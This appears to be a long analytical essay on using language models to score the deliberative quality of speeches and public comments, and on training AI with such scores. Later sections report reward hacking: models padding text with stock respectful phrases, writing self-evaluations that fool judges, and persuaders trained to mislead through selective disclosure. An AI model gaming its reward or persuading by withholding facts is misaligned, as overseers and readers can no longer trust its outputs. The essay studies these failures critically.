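|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQI | 0.40 | Respect toward groups, 0.60 | Level of justification, 0.08 | 0.59 |
| From papers | 0.49 | Respect and civility, 0.79 | Level of justification, 0.20 | 0.66 |
| From papers and transcripts | 0.46 | Civility and conflict management, 0.69 | Moderator efficacy, 0.22 | 0.61 |
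| From transcripts, English | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.83 | Emotional regulation, 0.15 | 0.62 |
| From transcripts, Hebrew | 0.58 | Decorum and tone, 0.80 | Chair's management, 0.36 | 0.59 |
| From transcripts, edited | 0.57 | Procedural decorum, 0.80 | Emotional regulation, 0.19 | 0.61 |

Shizgal and colleagues conclude that codebooks drawn from the transcripts are more reliable and about equally valid. They are right that agreement is higher, but the codebooks being compared measure different things. The English one scores decorum, staying on topic, solving problems, respectful engagement and emotional regulation. It has no category for whether speakers connect reasons to their demands. Omitting this category, on which models agree least, can raise average agreement, but it makes the codebook nearly useless for learning from people's reasons.

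### Why the results differ

Much of the gap between Liu's main figures and those of the other studies comes from Liu's use of AC1. Liu's kappas against the lead coder are no better than the agreement Jang and colleagues found between models and people. Liu also compared people with the median of 20 answers, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks, while Jang and colleagues compared models one at a time.

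Models can also differ in strictness, and Krippendorff's alpha counts that as disagreement. If one model gives every transcript half a point less than another, the two rank the transcripts identically, but alpha falls. Liu's models differed in this way, with Haiku giving 29 percent of the contributions a 0 for justification and Llama giving 13 percent. Sonnet gave 28 contributions a 3 and Llama gave none. In the Knesset study, the models' rank correlation on the DQI averaged 0.54 and alpha was 0.40, so some of their disagreement was probably about strictness.

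In the study by Jang and colleagues, the human annotators and all three models gave the third round of debate a lower average score for justification than the first. Comparisons between sets of speeches can therefore hold even when raters differ in strictness.

The length of the text probably matters too. The inputs to Liu's models were contributions of at most 200 words by one speaker. An average segment in the Knesset study contained about 50 turns, and the models gave each segment a single justification code. One model might base its code on the two best arguments in the segment, as the DQI's rules require, while another uses the general level. Shizgal and colleagues averaged these codes over each transcript before they calculated agreement. Averaging cancels some random errors but also makes the transcripts' scores more alike, so it's hard to say whether it raised or lowered agreement.

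Weak models are not the main explanation for the low agreement on justification. Liu's four models are now old, but Jang and colleagues used much newer ones, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which still reached a kappa of only 0.27. Human coders have the same difficulty, and a better model can't infer a rule that is missing from the codebook.

### When models agree and are still wrong

Shizgal and colleagues argue that agreement among models from different companies suggests that a codebook works, because the companies train their models on different data, which should give them different biases. If six models apply a category differently, its definition is probably unclear. But companies also train their models on much of the same public text, often with similar methods, so the models can agree because they share a mistake.

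Jang and colleagues provide a likely example. On the 105 turns that people also scored, the two models agreed with each other about appeals to the common good (kappa 0.49) more than either model agreed with either person (kappa 0.23 at most). Both models also gave higher average codes (1.21 and 1.48) than either person did (0.93 and 0.59). The people may have been too strict, especially as they didn't agree well with each other, but the models' agreement doesn't prove that the models were right.

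Agreement between repeated answers from one model is even weaker evidence, because a rater that called every argument "medium" would be just as consistent. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, had GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 rate 304 short arguments on the 15 qualities in Wachsmuth's taxonomy. The alpha between three runs of PaLM 2 was as high as 0.99, compared with 0.40 between three human experts.

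The same study found that adding PaLM 2's ratings to those of three experts raised overall agreement, and it recommends models as additional annotators partly for this reason. But the figures suggest that the rise came from PaLM 2's ratings agreeing with each other. Alpha fell from 0.40 to 0.37 when one PaLM 2 rating was added, exceeded 0.40 only with the third, and reached 0.50 with the fifth. By then most of the ratings came from PaLM 2, so alpha would have risen whether or not it judged well.

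Agreement between raters doesn't show that their scores are valid, so Shizgal and colleagues added a separate check of quality. They had GPT-6-luna, which was not one of the six raters, classify each of the 36,341 three-turn exchanges in the transcripts as good or bad deliberation. They used the share of good exchanges in each transcript as the standard for judging the codebooks, and every codebook's scores correlated with it at between 0.59 and 0.66.

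But that standard is itself a model's judgment. The researchers tested it on 50 exchanges that people had rated, and it matched those ratings on 82 percent. With so few exchanges, the true figure could plausibly be between about 69 and 90 percent. They had also discarded the exchanges on which their two annotators disagreed, so the test left out the hardest cases. If GPT-6-luna and the six raters all tend to mistake a calm tone for good deliberation, that shared error would inflate the correlations.

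The results also show that higher agreement does not always mean higher validity. The Hebrew codebook had an alpha of 0.58 and the DQI had an alpha of 0.40, but both correlated with the check at 0.59.

### Models that rate their own writing

Jang and colleagues also asked GPT-6-sol to rate the debates, all of which it had written. It gave its own turns an average of 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same turns an average of 1.95. Its kappa with the other two on justification was only 0.11 and 0.08. Jang and colleagues therefore left its ratings out of their main results.

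This looks like self-preference, a tendency for a model to rate its own writing too highly, but GPT-6-sol rated only its own debates, so it may be lenient about justification whoever the author is. It wasn't equally generous on everything, since its codes for the common good were close to Gemini's. To find out, each model would need to rate debates written by every model, including itself. If GPT-6-sol gave 2.75 to Claude's debates too, it would be lenient, but if it gave them 1.95 when the other raters thought them just as good, the problem would be self-preference.

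Until someone has run that test, it is safest to use raters from a different company than the model that wrote the text. The risk also applies outside simulated debates, because people increasingly use language models to write letters and comments. A council that used one model to score responses to a consultation on bus fares might favour residents who had written theirs with the same model.

### Wording, length and language

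Small changes to a prompt can change a model's ratings. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues wrote one version of their instructions with the definitions the experts had used and another with simpler definitions for students. GPT-3.5 gave mostly medium ratings with the expert version and more high ratings with the student version. When they also asked PaLM 2 to explain its ratings, the agreement among its runs fell from 0.98 or more to between 0.76 and 0.78. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may be more consistent, but Liu did not test other wordings and calls this the main open question about the results.

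A model may also give no rating. PaLM 2 failed to rate about 23 percent of the cases, mostly because its content rules blocked arguments that were offensive or dealt with subjects such as pornography. Because such gaps aren't random, they can bias the average rating. A rater with similar rules might have skipped parts of the Colombian ex-combatants' discussion about how to treat rapists, and the average would then have covered only the milder parts.

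Length is another possible shortcut. Oswald found that, in Reddit discussions, an automatic measure of toxicity combined with comment length corresponded to established indicators of deliberative quality. Some link with length is legitimate, since two complete justifications take more words than one. But Oswald's finding means that a rater can agree fairly well with human coders by detecting that a comment is long and polite. Liu told the models not to score length, and padding a statement is a simple way to test whether a model follows this instruction. If C added that it has rained all week, that the pavements are flooded and that everyone is tired of it, C would still have given only one illustration, so the justification code should stay at 1.

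Researchers know less about how the language of a speech affects its rating. Liu's speeches were in English, Shizgal and colleagues' transcripts in Hebrew and Jang and colleagues' debates in Korean, with the rating instructions in English. Raters had trouble agreeing on justification in all three, so language can't be the only cause. None of these studies had the same model score the same speeches in two languages. Such a test matters most for the rule about unstated links, which requires a model to judge what the people in the room would have understood. A model trained mainly on English text may miss a link that is obvious to Israeli legislators and mark the speaker down for leaving it out.

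### Whose judgment a model reproduces

If people read a codebook differently, a model's codes will match some people's reading better than others'. On counterarguments, the codes from Liu's models matched the collaborator's for 67 percent of the contributions and Liu's for 45 percent. In half of the 110 cases where their codes differed from Liu's, the models had found no counterargument because the speaker did not explicitly name an opposing position. A researcher who used these models to code all of Hansard would apply this stricter reading to every speech, perhaps without knowing that there was another.

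Combining several models' ratings doesn't remove the problem. In one contribution, a minister answered an objection that nobody had voiced. Haiku gave the top code for a reasoned response to the objection, Sonnet gave the middle code because the speaker had raised the objection only to offer reassurance, and Qwen gave a 0 for not engaging with any opposing position. The median is the middle code, which hides the disagreement about whether answering an unvoiced objection should count.

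Liu found that, for justification and respect, disagreement among the models predicted disagreement between the two human coders hardly better than chance. Model disagreement is therefore a poor way to choose which speeches to send to human coders for those two measures.

Julia Romberg and three colleagues argued in 2025 for a "perspectivist turn" in judging the quality of arguments. They proposed keeping each annotator's judgment, along with information about who the annotators are, because several judgments of the same argument may be reasonable. This suits differences in interpretation better than mistakes, such as missing a sentence, which the team should correct. For example, one coder may think that a story about a mother walking home in the rain supports free buses, while another thinks it is only an illustration. Recording a single final code would discard useful information about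 their disagreement.

The wording of the prompt can affect whose view a model reproduces. In Mirzakhmedova and colleagues' study, the experts and students agreed only weakly with each other, with an alpha of 0.25. GPT-3.5's ratings were closer to the experts' when the prompt used the experts' definitions and closer to the students' when it used the students' definitions, while PaLM 2's tended to be closer to the experts' with either set. Those comparisons covered only arguments on which all three members of a group agreed, so they are weak evidence of how the models handle arguments that divide people. Researchers should decide whose judgment they want and check that the model follows it.

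### Checks before relying on the codes

Suppose the council receives 50,000 written comments on bus fares and wants a model to code them for level of justification. At least two people who did not write the codebook should first code some of the comments separately. If they can't agree on an indicator, the council should rewrite the definitions before it tries any model. Liu likewise recommends revising the rules for counterarguments and having people review those codes in the meantime.

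The test set should come from the council's own comments and include enough examples of the rare codes. If only one comment in 200 deserves a 3, a random sample of 200 will probably contain one or none, too few to show whether the model can recognise a 3. The council could search for longer and more detailed comments to add, but it should report results for them separately from the random sample. It should also hold back some comments until the prompt is final, because a prompt adjusted to fit the test set will seem more accurate than it is.

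The report on the test should include a table of how often each pair of codes occurred, a statistic such as kappa, and the score of a dummy rater that always gives the most common code. A model that scores barely higher than the dummy rater isn't worth using, even if its percent agreement is high. The council should also count the comments that the model refused to rate and check what they were about.

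Researchers can then alter some comments and check whether the codes change when they should. Rewording the prompt, padding a comment, correcting its spelling or adding "I admire bus riders" should not change the justification code. Deleting the sentence that links a reason to the demand should lower the code, unless the link is obvious or another complete justification remains. These tests don't need a large set of human codes, because researchers know in advance how each change should affect the code.

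The company that runs the model may replace it, so the council should record the exact version, save every answer and repeat the test after any change. It should also use the codes only for what the test supports. If the model's codes and the coders' codes both show that comments from one district are better justified on average, but often differ on single comments, the council can use the model's codes to compare districts, but shouldn't use them to decide whose comment deserves to be read.

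## Turning scores into a training signal for values

A council that has scored 50,000 comments on bus fares could also use the scores to train an AI assistant that learns from the comments what residents care about and proposes transport policies. The council could reward the assistant for writing justifications that score well. It could give high-scoring comments more weight in training. Or it could use a minimum score only to leave out comments that give no reason.

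No published study appears to have trained a model on DQI scores in any of these ways. The 2025 survey *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* discusses such scores as tools for analysing discussions and finding good comments to highlight. But researchers have tried something close to each design with other measures.

### Rewarding good justifications

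In the reward design, the model writes a justification *y*, a rater gives it a score Q(*y*), and training makes high-scoring texts more likely. Training usually maximises

E[Q(*y*)] − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the same model before training, KL measures how far the two have drifted apart, and λ sets the penalty for drifting. The model would learn to link reasons to a demand, mention the common good and acknowledge the other side. It would learn nothing about the residents, because their comments don't appear in the formula.

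The closest trial used Wachsmuth's taxonomy of argument quality. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) hypothesized that a model that argues better will also judge better. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and had a small language model argue each one from five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. The model wrote eight answers per prompt, compared them in pairs, and received more reward for the ones it preferred.

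After training, the model gave more consistent verdicts. Reversing the order of the options in an ambiguous dilemma changed its choice 6.6 percent of the time, down from 14.3 percent. But its judgment did not improve. Given everyday conflicts told from each side, it agreed with whoever was telling the story about as often as before (44 percent of the time, compared with 45). Its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5 to 53.4 percent.

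This is weak evidence against the hypothesis. The researchers trained only one small model and ran each version of the training once. They also didn't have anyone rate the trained model's arguments, so it may not have learned to argue better.

Two other projects train models to argue better without trying to teach them values. *InspireDebate* (2025) trains a debating model on pairs of responses, favouring the one that scores higher on several dimensions of quality. *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback* (2024) teaches a model to rewrite inappropriate arguments.

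### Weighting people's reasons

In the weighting design, the comments themselves are the data. The council fits a model of what residents value by minimising

*L* = −Σᵢ *w*ᵢ log P(*d*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

where *d*ᵢ is resident *i*'s demand, *r*ᵢ is the reason given for it, P is the probability that the model assigns to the two together, and *w*ᵢ is the comment's score. The model would learn the residents' values, but mostly from the residents who argued best.

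*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) came close to this with a simulated racing car. People watched pairs of short clips and said which they preferred and why, for example because the car in the other clip had driven onto the grass. Usually, a preference for the first clip gets the label 1, a preference for the second gets 0 and indifference gets 0.5. In this study, the label also depended on the reason. For example, a preference for the first clip might get 1 if the reason was safety and 0.75 if it was anything else.

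A reward model then learned to predict the labels from

P(first) = exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the total rewards it gives to the two clips. For a single pair, the fit is best when P(first) equals the label. A label of 0.75 therefore asks for a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.1, while a label of 1 pushes the gap up without limit. In tests with real users, the safety reasons could make the car drive more safely, sometimes at a cost to its performance or to other aspects of safety.

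These labels depend on the kind of reason someone gives, not on how well they argue it. "Grass" is a good answer in this experiment but would earn almost nothing on the DQI. The labels also change how strongly the model assumes a person prefers something. If the council used DQI scores in that way, it would treat a badly argued preference as a weak one, even though C, whose mother walks home in the rain, may care about fares more than anyone else at the meeting.

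Other projects use written reasons for training without scoring them. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) supplements the usual preference data with explanations of why one answer is better than another. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards a model for writing critiques that resemble human critiques.

### Filtering out claims with no reason

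The filter design uses the same loss but allows only two weights:

*w*ᵢ = 1 if *J*ᵢ ≥ *t*, and 0 otherwise

Here *J*ᵢ is the level of justification and *t* is the minimum. With *t* = 1, the model learns from every comment that gives any reason, and each counts equally.

Behrendt, Wagner and Harmeling (*Supporting Online Discussions*, 2024) added AQuA scoring of each comment to adhocracy+, a platform for public participation. The software moves the three highest-scoring comments to the top and highlights them if they pass a threshold. The threshold affects what participants see first, but no model learns values from the comments that pass.

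This is the least ambitious design, and the score is better suited to it than to the others. But the design relies on level of justification, the code on which the two independent models in the study by Jang and colleagues agreed least. In Liu's study, a filter using Claude Haiku would have discarded more than twice as many contributions as one using Llama. Someone who writes only "Keep fares" has still said what they want, so the filter should remove that comment from the evidence about reasons but leave it in the count of opinions.

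### Opposed conclusions with the same score

Statement A is a request for free buses, statement B is a request for the council to keep fares, and both score 8. If a model in the reward design writes A with probability *p* and B otherwise, its average score is 8*p* + 8(1 − *p*), which is 8 whatever *p* is. Training on this score therefore doesn't push the model toward either side. The model keeps its previous leaning, which came from its earlier training and not from the residents.

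When two statements do score differently, the difference may have nothing to do with values. For the reward formula above, the best possible model satisfies

π(D) / π(B) = π₀(D) / π₀(B) × exp((Q(D) − Q(B)) / λ)

Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write D (a request for free buses) or B, and that λ is 1. If a lenient rater gives D a 9, the trained model writes D 73 percent of the time. If a strict rater gives D a 6, it writes D 12 percent of the time. How often the model asks for free buses would therefore depend on how the rater interprets "I value every concern raised".

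The DQI requires only complete inferences, and people can supply two of those for nearly any demand, so rewarding high DQI scores may not favour good conclusions, even in the long run. A more demanding standard might, because good reasons may be easier to find for good conclusions. The experiment by De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues also gives reason for doubt. Training changed the model's style in much the same direction under all five ethical frameworks, and the researchers warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict chosen in advance.

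A second signal is therefore needed to choose between conclusions. Some fields have an obvious one. Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained an agent to choose treatments for patients with sepsis. They kept the usual medical reward and added another from a debate, in which two agents cite evidence for competing treatments and a judge picks the winner. The judge strongly favoured the resulting decisions, which did hardly any worse on the medical reward. The council has no equivalent of that reward, because residents disagree about whether cleaner air is worth a less frequent bus.

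### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine takes its second signal from the people in the discussion. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes this system of language models, built to write statements that a divided group can endorse. Members of a small group, typically five people, each write a short opinion in private. One model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts from each member's opinion how that member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings in a simulated election, giving each equal weight. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

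In the experiments, participants ranked statements by how far they agreed with them and rated the quality of each statement's argument, regardless of their own opinion. The rankings trained the model that predicts votes, so agreement decides which draft wins. Quality still affects what the system drafts, because the drafting model learned from statements that participants had rated as high in quality, as *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains.

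Nobody scored the reasons members gave for their opinions. According to the 2026 paper, the original design deliberately set aside the substance of opinions and prioritized combining them fairly.

Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. People in the minority made up 29 percent of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, roughly proportional to their numbers, and a somewhat higher weight of 0.36 in the statements revised after the criticisms.

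Endorsement has its own weaknesses as a signal. Tessler and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement. They also suggest that people may endorse a statement because the process seemed fair rather than because they fully agree with it. Like other preference data, a ranking doesn't record people's reasons.

### When better arguments count for more

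Suppose 100 residents comment on bus fares. Sixty want free buses and give reasons like C's, which score 2. Forty want to keep fares and give reasons like B's, which score 8. If the council weights each resident by score, support for free buses is

(60 × 2) / (60 × 2 + 40 × 8) = 120 / 440 = 27%

Each opponent now counts as much as four supporters, so free buses would need more than 80 supporters out of 100 to win. The result also depends on which version of the score the council uses.

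| Rule | Support for free buses |
|---|---|
| Count every resident once | 60% |
| Weight by the average code on the 1-to-4 scale | 40% |
| Weight by level of justification | 33% |
| Weight by total score | 27% |
| Leave out residents below level 1 for justification | 60% |
| Leave out residents below level 2 for justification | 0% |

The filter is harmless at level 1 and worse than any of the weights at level 2, where it removes all sixty supporters.

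The best argument for weighting is an analogy with measurement. If ten people estimate the length of a bridge, it makes sense to rely more on those who measured carefully, because the bridge has only one length. Each resident, however, knows something about their own life that the others don't, so their statements aren't estimates of a single quantity. C's story is brief, but it makes clear what C cares about. Weighting makes more sense for factual claims, such as how many buses the city would lose without fares, but the DQI doesn't check facts.

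An obvious objection to weighting is that it gives more say to articulate people, who may also be better off, since working-class participants scored lower at EuroPolis. The Habermas Machine gives everyone an equal vote, but this doesn't entirely remove the problem. Tessler and colleagues (2026) note that its vote-predicting model may misinterpret people who struggle to express themselves or don't write in standard English. The winning statement would then favour people whose views the model had interpreted correctly.

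### Ways to make the scores fairer

The council could count each distinct reason once, however many people give it. This would stop a campaign from winning by sending the same letter a thousand times. But the result depends on what counts as distinct. If the sixty supporters' stories all amount to "some people can't afford the fare", free buses have one reason to B's two, or 33 percent of the total. If every story is its own reason, they have 60 out of 62, or 97 percent. The rule also gives a hardship that sixty people share no more weight than a hardship that affects one person. The council could use this rule to list considerations for councillors to read, but not to measure what residents want.

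Another reply is to help people state their reasons, and there is some evidence that this works. In the chat experiment by Li and colleagues, groups whose members had first answered a chatbot's questions scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had reflected alone in writing. Solitary writing mainly improved the messages of people who felt best prepared, while the chatbot helped participants more generally. An assistant that only asks questions might therefore narrow the gap between articulate people and others. The 2026 paper on the Habermas Machine also proposes such coaching, but warns of the risk of manipulation in one-to-one conversations that build rapport.

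Suppose a coach helps each of the sixty to say, "Many people here walk because they can't afford the fare, and free buses would carry them." That is a complete justification and appeals to the interests of badly-off people, so each person's score rises from 2 to 4. Support for free buses rises only to 43 percent. The supporters would need an average score above 5.3 to regain a majority. If coaching brought everyone up to 8, the weights would be equal and the council could drop them. Coaching is worthwhile in itself, but it doesn't justify weighting people by any remaining gap in scores.

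A better reply is to score the reasons but count the people equally. Support for free buses stays at 60 percent, and the scores affect only how the model explains that support. This solves the problem for the question residents answered, but the problem can return when the model predicts their views on a new one. If the council considered a free pass for people on low incomes, C's story suggests that C would welcome it. A model that had mostly ignored low-scoring reasons would have recorded that sixty people want free buses but not why, so it might miss a policy that many of them would accept.

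The council could avoid this by treating a low score as a cue to ask a question, which would direct its attention to the people it understands least. For example, when C mentions the walk home, the assistant could ask whether a pass for people who can't afford the fare would be enough.

It is also possible to keep groups apart instead of averaging them. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn one reward for each value and a separate set of weights for each group:

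*R*ⱼ = *W*ⱼ · **R**

where **R** lists the rewards for the separate values and *W*ⱼ contains the weights that group *j* gives them. One group of residents might put most weight on access to jobs and another on frequent buses. The method learns from comparisons between pairs of options, so being articulate brings no direct advantage, but the researchers tested it only on simulated problems. It also leaves the council to decide what to do when the groups disagree.

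### Reasons made up afterwards

All this assumes that the reasons people state are related to what they value. Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that human reasoning evolved largely to produce and evaluate justifications in arguments with others. As Li and colleagues summarise the theory, people who reason alone tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. If so, many of the comments may contain reasons that residents found after taking a side.

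A 2013 experiment by Philip Fernbach and colleagues is consistent with this. Asking people to explain step by step how a policy would work made their views less extreme, but asking them to list reasons for their position did not. This raises a concern about the DQI, which gives its top justification code to anyone who lists two complete reasons.

A reason that comes after a judgment can still be true, though. Someone may instantly hate a plan and only later realize that it would cut her off from her sister. The important question is whether her view would change if the reason no longer applied. Someone who wants an outcome only for its effects, like the flu shot in de Font-Reaulx's example, should stop wanting it once the effects are gone.

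B wants to keep fares because free travel would mean fewer and slower buses. The council could ask B to imagine that a national grant replaced the lost fares and paid for enough extra buses to prevent delays. If B would then accept free travel, the stated reasons probably explain B's view. If B would still keep fares, B has another reason, perhaps a belief that people should pay for what they use. B's original statement scores 8 either way.

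Talking to people about their reasons may help to predict their choices, but the evidence is limited. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) built a personal reward model for each participant from a dialogue that encouraged reflection. In a study of moral dilemmas for self-driving cars, these models predicted participants' judgments with 65 percent accuracy, compared with 53 percent for a baseline system. Only nine people took part, and the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 percentage points.

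Better prediction wouldn't prove that the stated reasons were the real ones. In *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment*, explanations written by a language model improved preference learning, even though they weren't reports of what had led people to choose one answer over another.

How much this matters depends on what the assistant is for. A reason that B can defend in public is enough for negotiating the shared standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want AI systems to follow, but it is less useful for predicting what B will accept. An assistant that took B's statement at face value might recommend the grant and free buses, and B might still object.

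## What training a model to raise the score would do

If calling an opponent's question important raises a model's score on the Discourse Quality Index, a model trained to raise that score will learn to make the remark whether or not it fits. The Members of Parliament who debated women's issues in 1998 may have made such remarks out of mere courtesy, but not to raise their scores, because the index appeared five years later. Vocabulary tests have the same weakness. A test of fifty words can give a good estimate of how many words a pupil knows, but not if the pupil learned those fifty words the night before.

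*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the score that a language-model judge gives a text *y* as

J(*y*) = r(*y*) + B(*y*) + ε

Here r is the text's true quality, B is the judge's bias, such as a preference for long or flattering text, and ε is random error. When a researcher compares two debates, B does little harm if it is about the same in both. But training favours whatever raises J, and B may be easier to raise than r. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its reward without getting better at what the reward is meant to measure.

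### The cheapest way to the top of each code

The table covers the four codes in the total score.

| Code | Cheapest way to the top | What the text can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | Add a second complete reason, even one that follows from the same effect | Costs, evidence and side effects |
| Appeal to the common good | Add "that is best for society" | How society would gain |
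| Respect toward groups | Praise a group once | Any fairness in the other remarks about it |
| Respect toward counterarguments | Say that a concern is fair, or that you value it | An answer to the concern |

Constructive politics is just as cheap, since "or at least make them free on Sundays" is a compromise that fits the debate.

Statement D uses all four methods in the table. It ends with "That is best for society. I admire bus riders, and I value every concern raised," which would fit equally well after "keep fares". A lenient rater would give those fifteen words five of D's nine points. If C's speaker added them to the story about the mother walking home in the rain, C's score would rise from 2 to 7, one point below A's.

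Justification is the hardest of the four codes to game, because a stock phrase can't supply an inference. A model has to write two inferences that connect something to the demand, and a reader can dispute them. But both inferences can have little substance, as D shows.

### Strict and lenient raters

A scores 8 with any rater, while D scores 6 with a strict one and 9 with a lenient one. If the rater is lenient with probability *q*, D's expected score is

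6(1 − *q*) + 9*q* = 6 + 3*q*

This exceeds 8 when *q* is above two thirds. From then on, training prefers the emptier statement.

Training can also turn a small advantage in average score into a large difference in behaviour. At *q* = 0.8, D averages 8.4, which is 0.4 more than A. A researcher who was only describing the debate might ignore that gap. But if a model starts out equally likely to write A or D, then after training under the reward formula with a penalty for drifting, it would write D 60 percent of the time if λ is 1, and 98 percent of the time if λ is 0.1.

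Taking the majority verdict of three independent raters makes this slightly worse, because majority voting amplifies the more common reading. The probability of a lenient majority is *q*²(3 − 2*q*), so D now overtakes A once *q* passes 0.61.

Strict raters would help at first, because D stays at 6 when *q* is zero. But the model could then replace "I value every concern raised" in D with A's sentence, "The worry about the budget is a fair one", which satisfies strict raters because it names a concern. D would then score 9 from every rater. A could also reach 9 by adding that it admires bus riders, and the score would no longer distinguish the two.

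A better remedy is to change the codebook so that the top code requires an answer to the concern. A would then have to say where the money would come from. *RubricArmor* (2026) takes this approach, repairing defects in rubrics (written lists of criteria for judging an answer) before training begins. Finding the defects is difficult, since a model in training may exploit weaknesses nobody has noticed.

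### Scores near the ceiling

The score also becomes less useful when most of a model's drafts score near the top. Language models can already match people's average scores for discussion quality, and their scores vary much less between discussions.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers. The model gave 59 of 60 sampled interpretations the top score for coherence. In its explanations, it usually called a sentence coherent if it contained no contradiction. People who rated the same sample found real differences in how accurately the sentences captured what the speakers meant.

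Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt and convert each reward *R* into an advantage:

advantage = (*R* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *JudgePanel* that a saturated part of the reward provides no useful signal, because all the answers get nearly the same value for it. In their training runs, the reward for following the required format saturated after about 50 steps.

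Rater errors then matter more, because a one-point mistake can affect training as much as a serious fault in an answer. Suppose a model writes eight answers that all deserve a 9, and the rater mistakenly gives one of them an 8. That answer's advantage is −2.6. It would be the same if the answer had deserved and received a 3, because the formula divides by the spread of the scores.

Qian and colleagues address this by raising the weight of any part of the reward that is below its target and lowering the weight of parts that have reached theirs. This worked better than fixed weights for training a judge. But a score on a DQI code may be low for a good reason, as it was for constructive politics in the Commons debate. The scheme would keep raising the weight on constructive politics, up to a limit, and the model would learn to offer compromises where none made sense.

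### What happens when models train against raters

The direct evidence comes from rubrics other than the DQI. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on medical and science rubrics and graded their answers with two judges, one used in training and a stronger one that was not. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better answers. *RubricArmor* cites similar work in which models met a rubric's literal requirements while the overall quality of their answers fell.

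Models sometimes game the score blatantly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions models that wrote long evaluations of their own answers, which fooled the models checking the criteria. With the DQI, the equivalent would be to end a speech by claiming to have fully justified its demand and respected every opposing view.

A more ordinary problem is that the model may learn to write longer answers. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews a 2024 study of chat models by Singhal and colleagues, in which a reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement from training on human feedback. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on a simple rule based on model size. Some of the extra length may be useful, but a rater that favours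 length will also reward padding.

Correcting for length may replace one bias with another, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026). By one of its measures, answers that endorsed what the user had done were about 125 characters shorter than others, so a penalty on length could reward agreement. Another measure of agreement showed no reliable difference. The paper also notes that reward models give higher scores to a confident tone, which encourages models to drop hedges even when they are uncertain. The DQI has no code for tone, but a model rater might be more likely to code a link as complete if the text said "will" instead of "might".

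A convincing explanation can also make mistakes harder to see. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 students to judge whether answers to maths problems were right. The students judged correctly 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's justification. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the justifications clearly didn't help much.

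Zhu and colleagues also followed a small model through its training, with other models as raters. They looked at wrong answers that the raters had accepted without seeing an explanation. The model's explanations led raters to catch 72 percent of these errors before preference training and 60 percent afterwards. The researchers suggest that more fluent writing had removed the cues that revealed errors. This is directly relevant to the DQI because the index gives full marks to a smooth and complete inference from a false premise.

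Imperfect rewards don't always spoil training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) defends learning from noisy rewards. In its experiments, answer length changed in much the same way with 10 percent noise as with none. But random errors partly cancel out over many examples, whereas a lenient rater makes the same mistake about D every time.

Training on a model's judgments can also succeed. In *SpeakRL*, Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) rewarded a booking assistant for asking clarifying questions that a language model judged to be relevant, clear and specific. The assistant's success rate on simulated bookings rose from 25.6 to 46.2 percent and its conversations got shorter, although the reward didn't include booking success. They warn that the reward doesn't penalize unnecessary questions, so it could encourage long or repetitive ones in other settings. They could tell that the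 questions were useful by whether bookings went through, but a council has no equally easy way to check a justification for free buses.

### Rewards for changing a listener's mind

Another way to avoid stock phrases would be to reward the model only when its argument changes somebody's mind. Han, Liu and You (2026), in *ToMAP*, trained small models in this way, with another language model as the listener. If S is the listener's agreement with a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1, the reward for raising it is

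(S after − S before) / (1 − S before)

If an argument raised a listener's agreement with free buses from 0.2 to 0.6, it would earn 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. An argument for keeping fares that had the same effect would earn the same, whether or not either argument was true. One of the trained models, with only 3 billion parameters, shifted listeners' agreement by an average of 17.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for GPT-4o.

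In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) rewarded a model according to the listener's final stance, regardless of the facts. They describe how a persuader can succeed without lying by choosing what to reveal, and note that partial disclosure often works better than full transparency. The trained model also became more persuasive to listener models it had not trained with.

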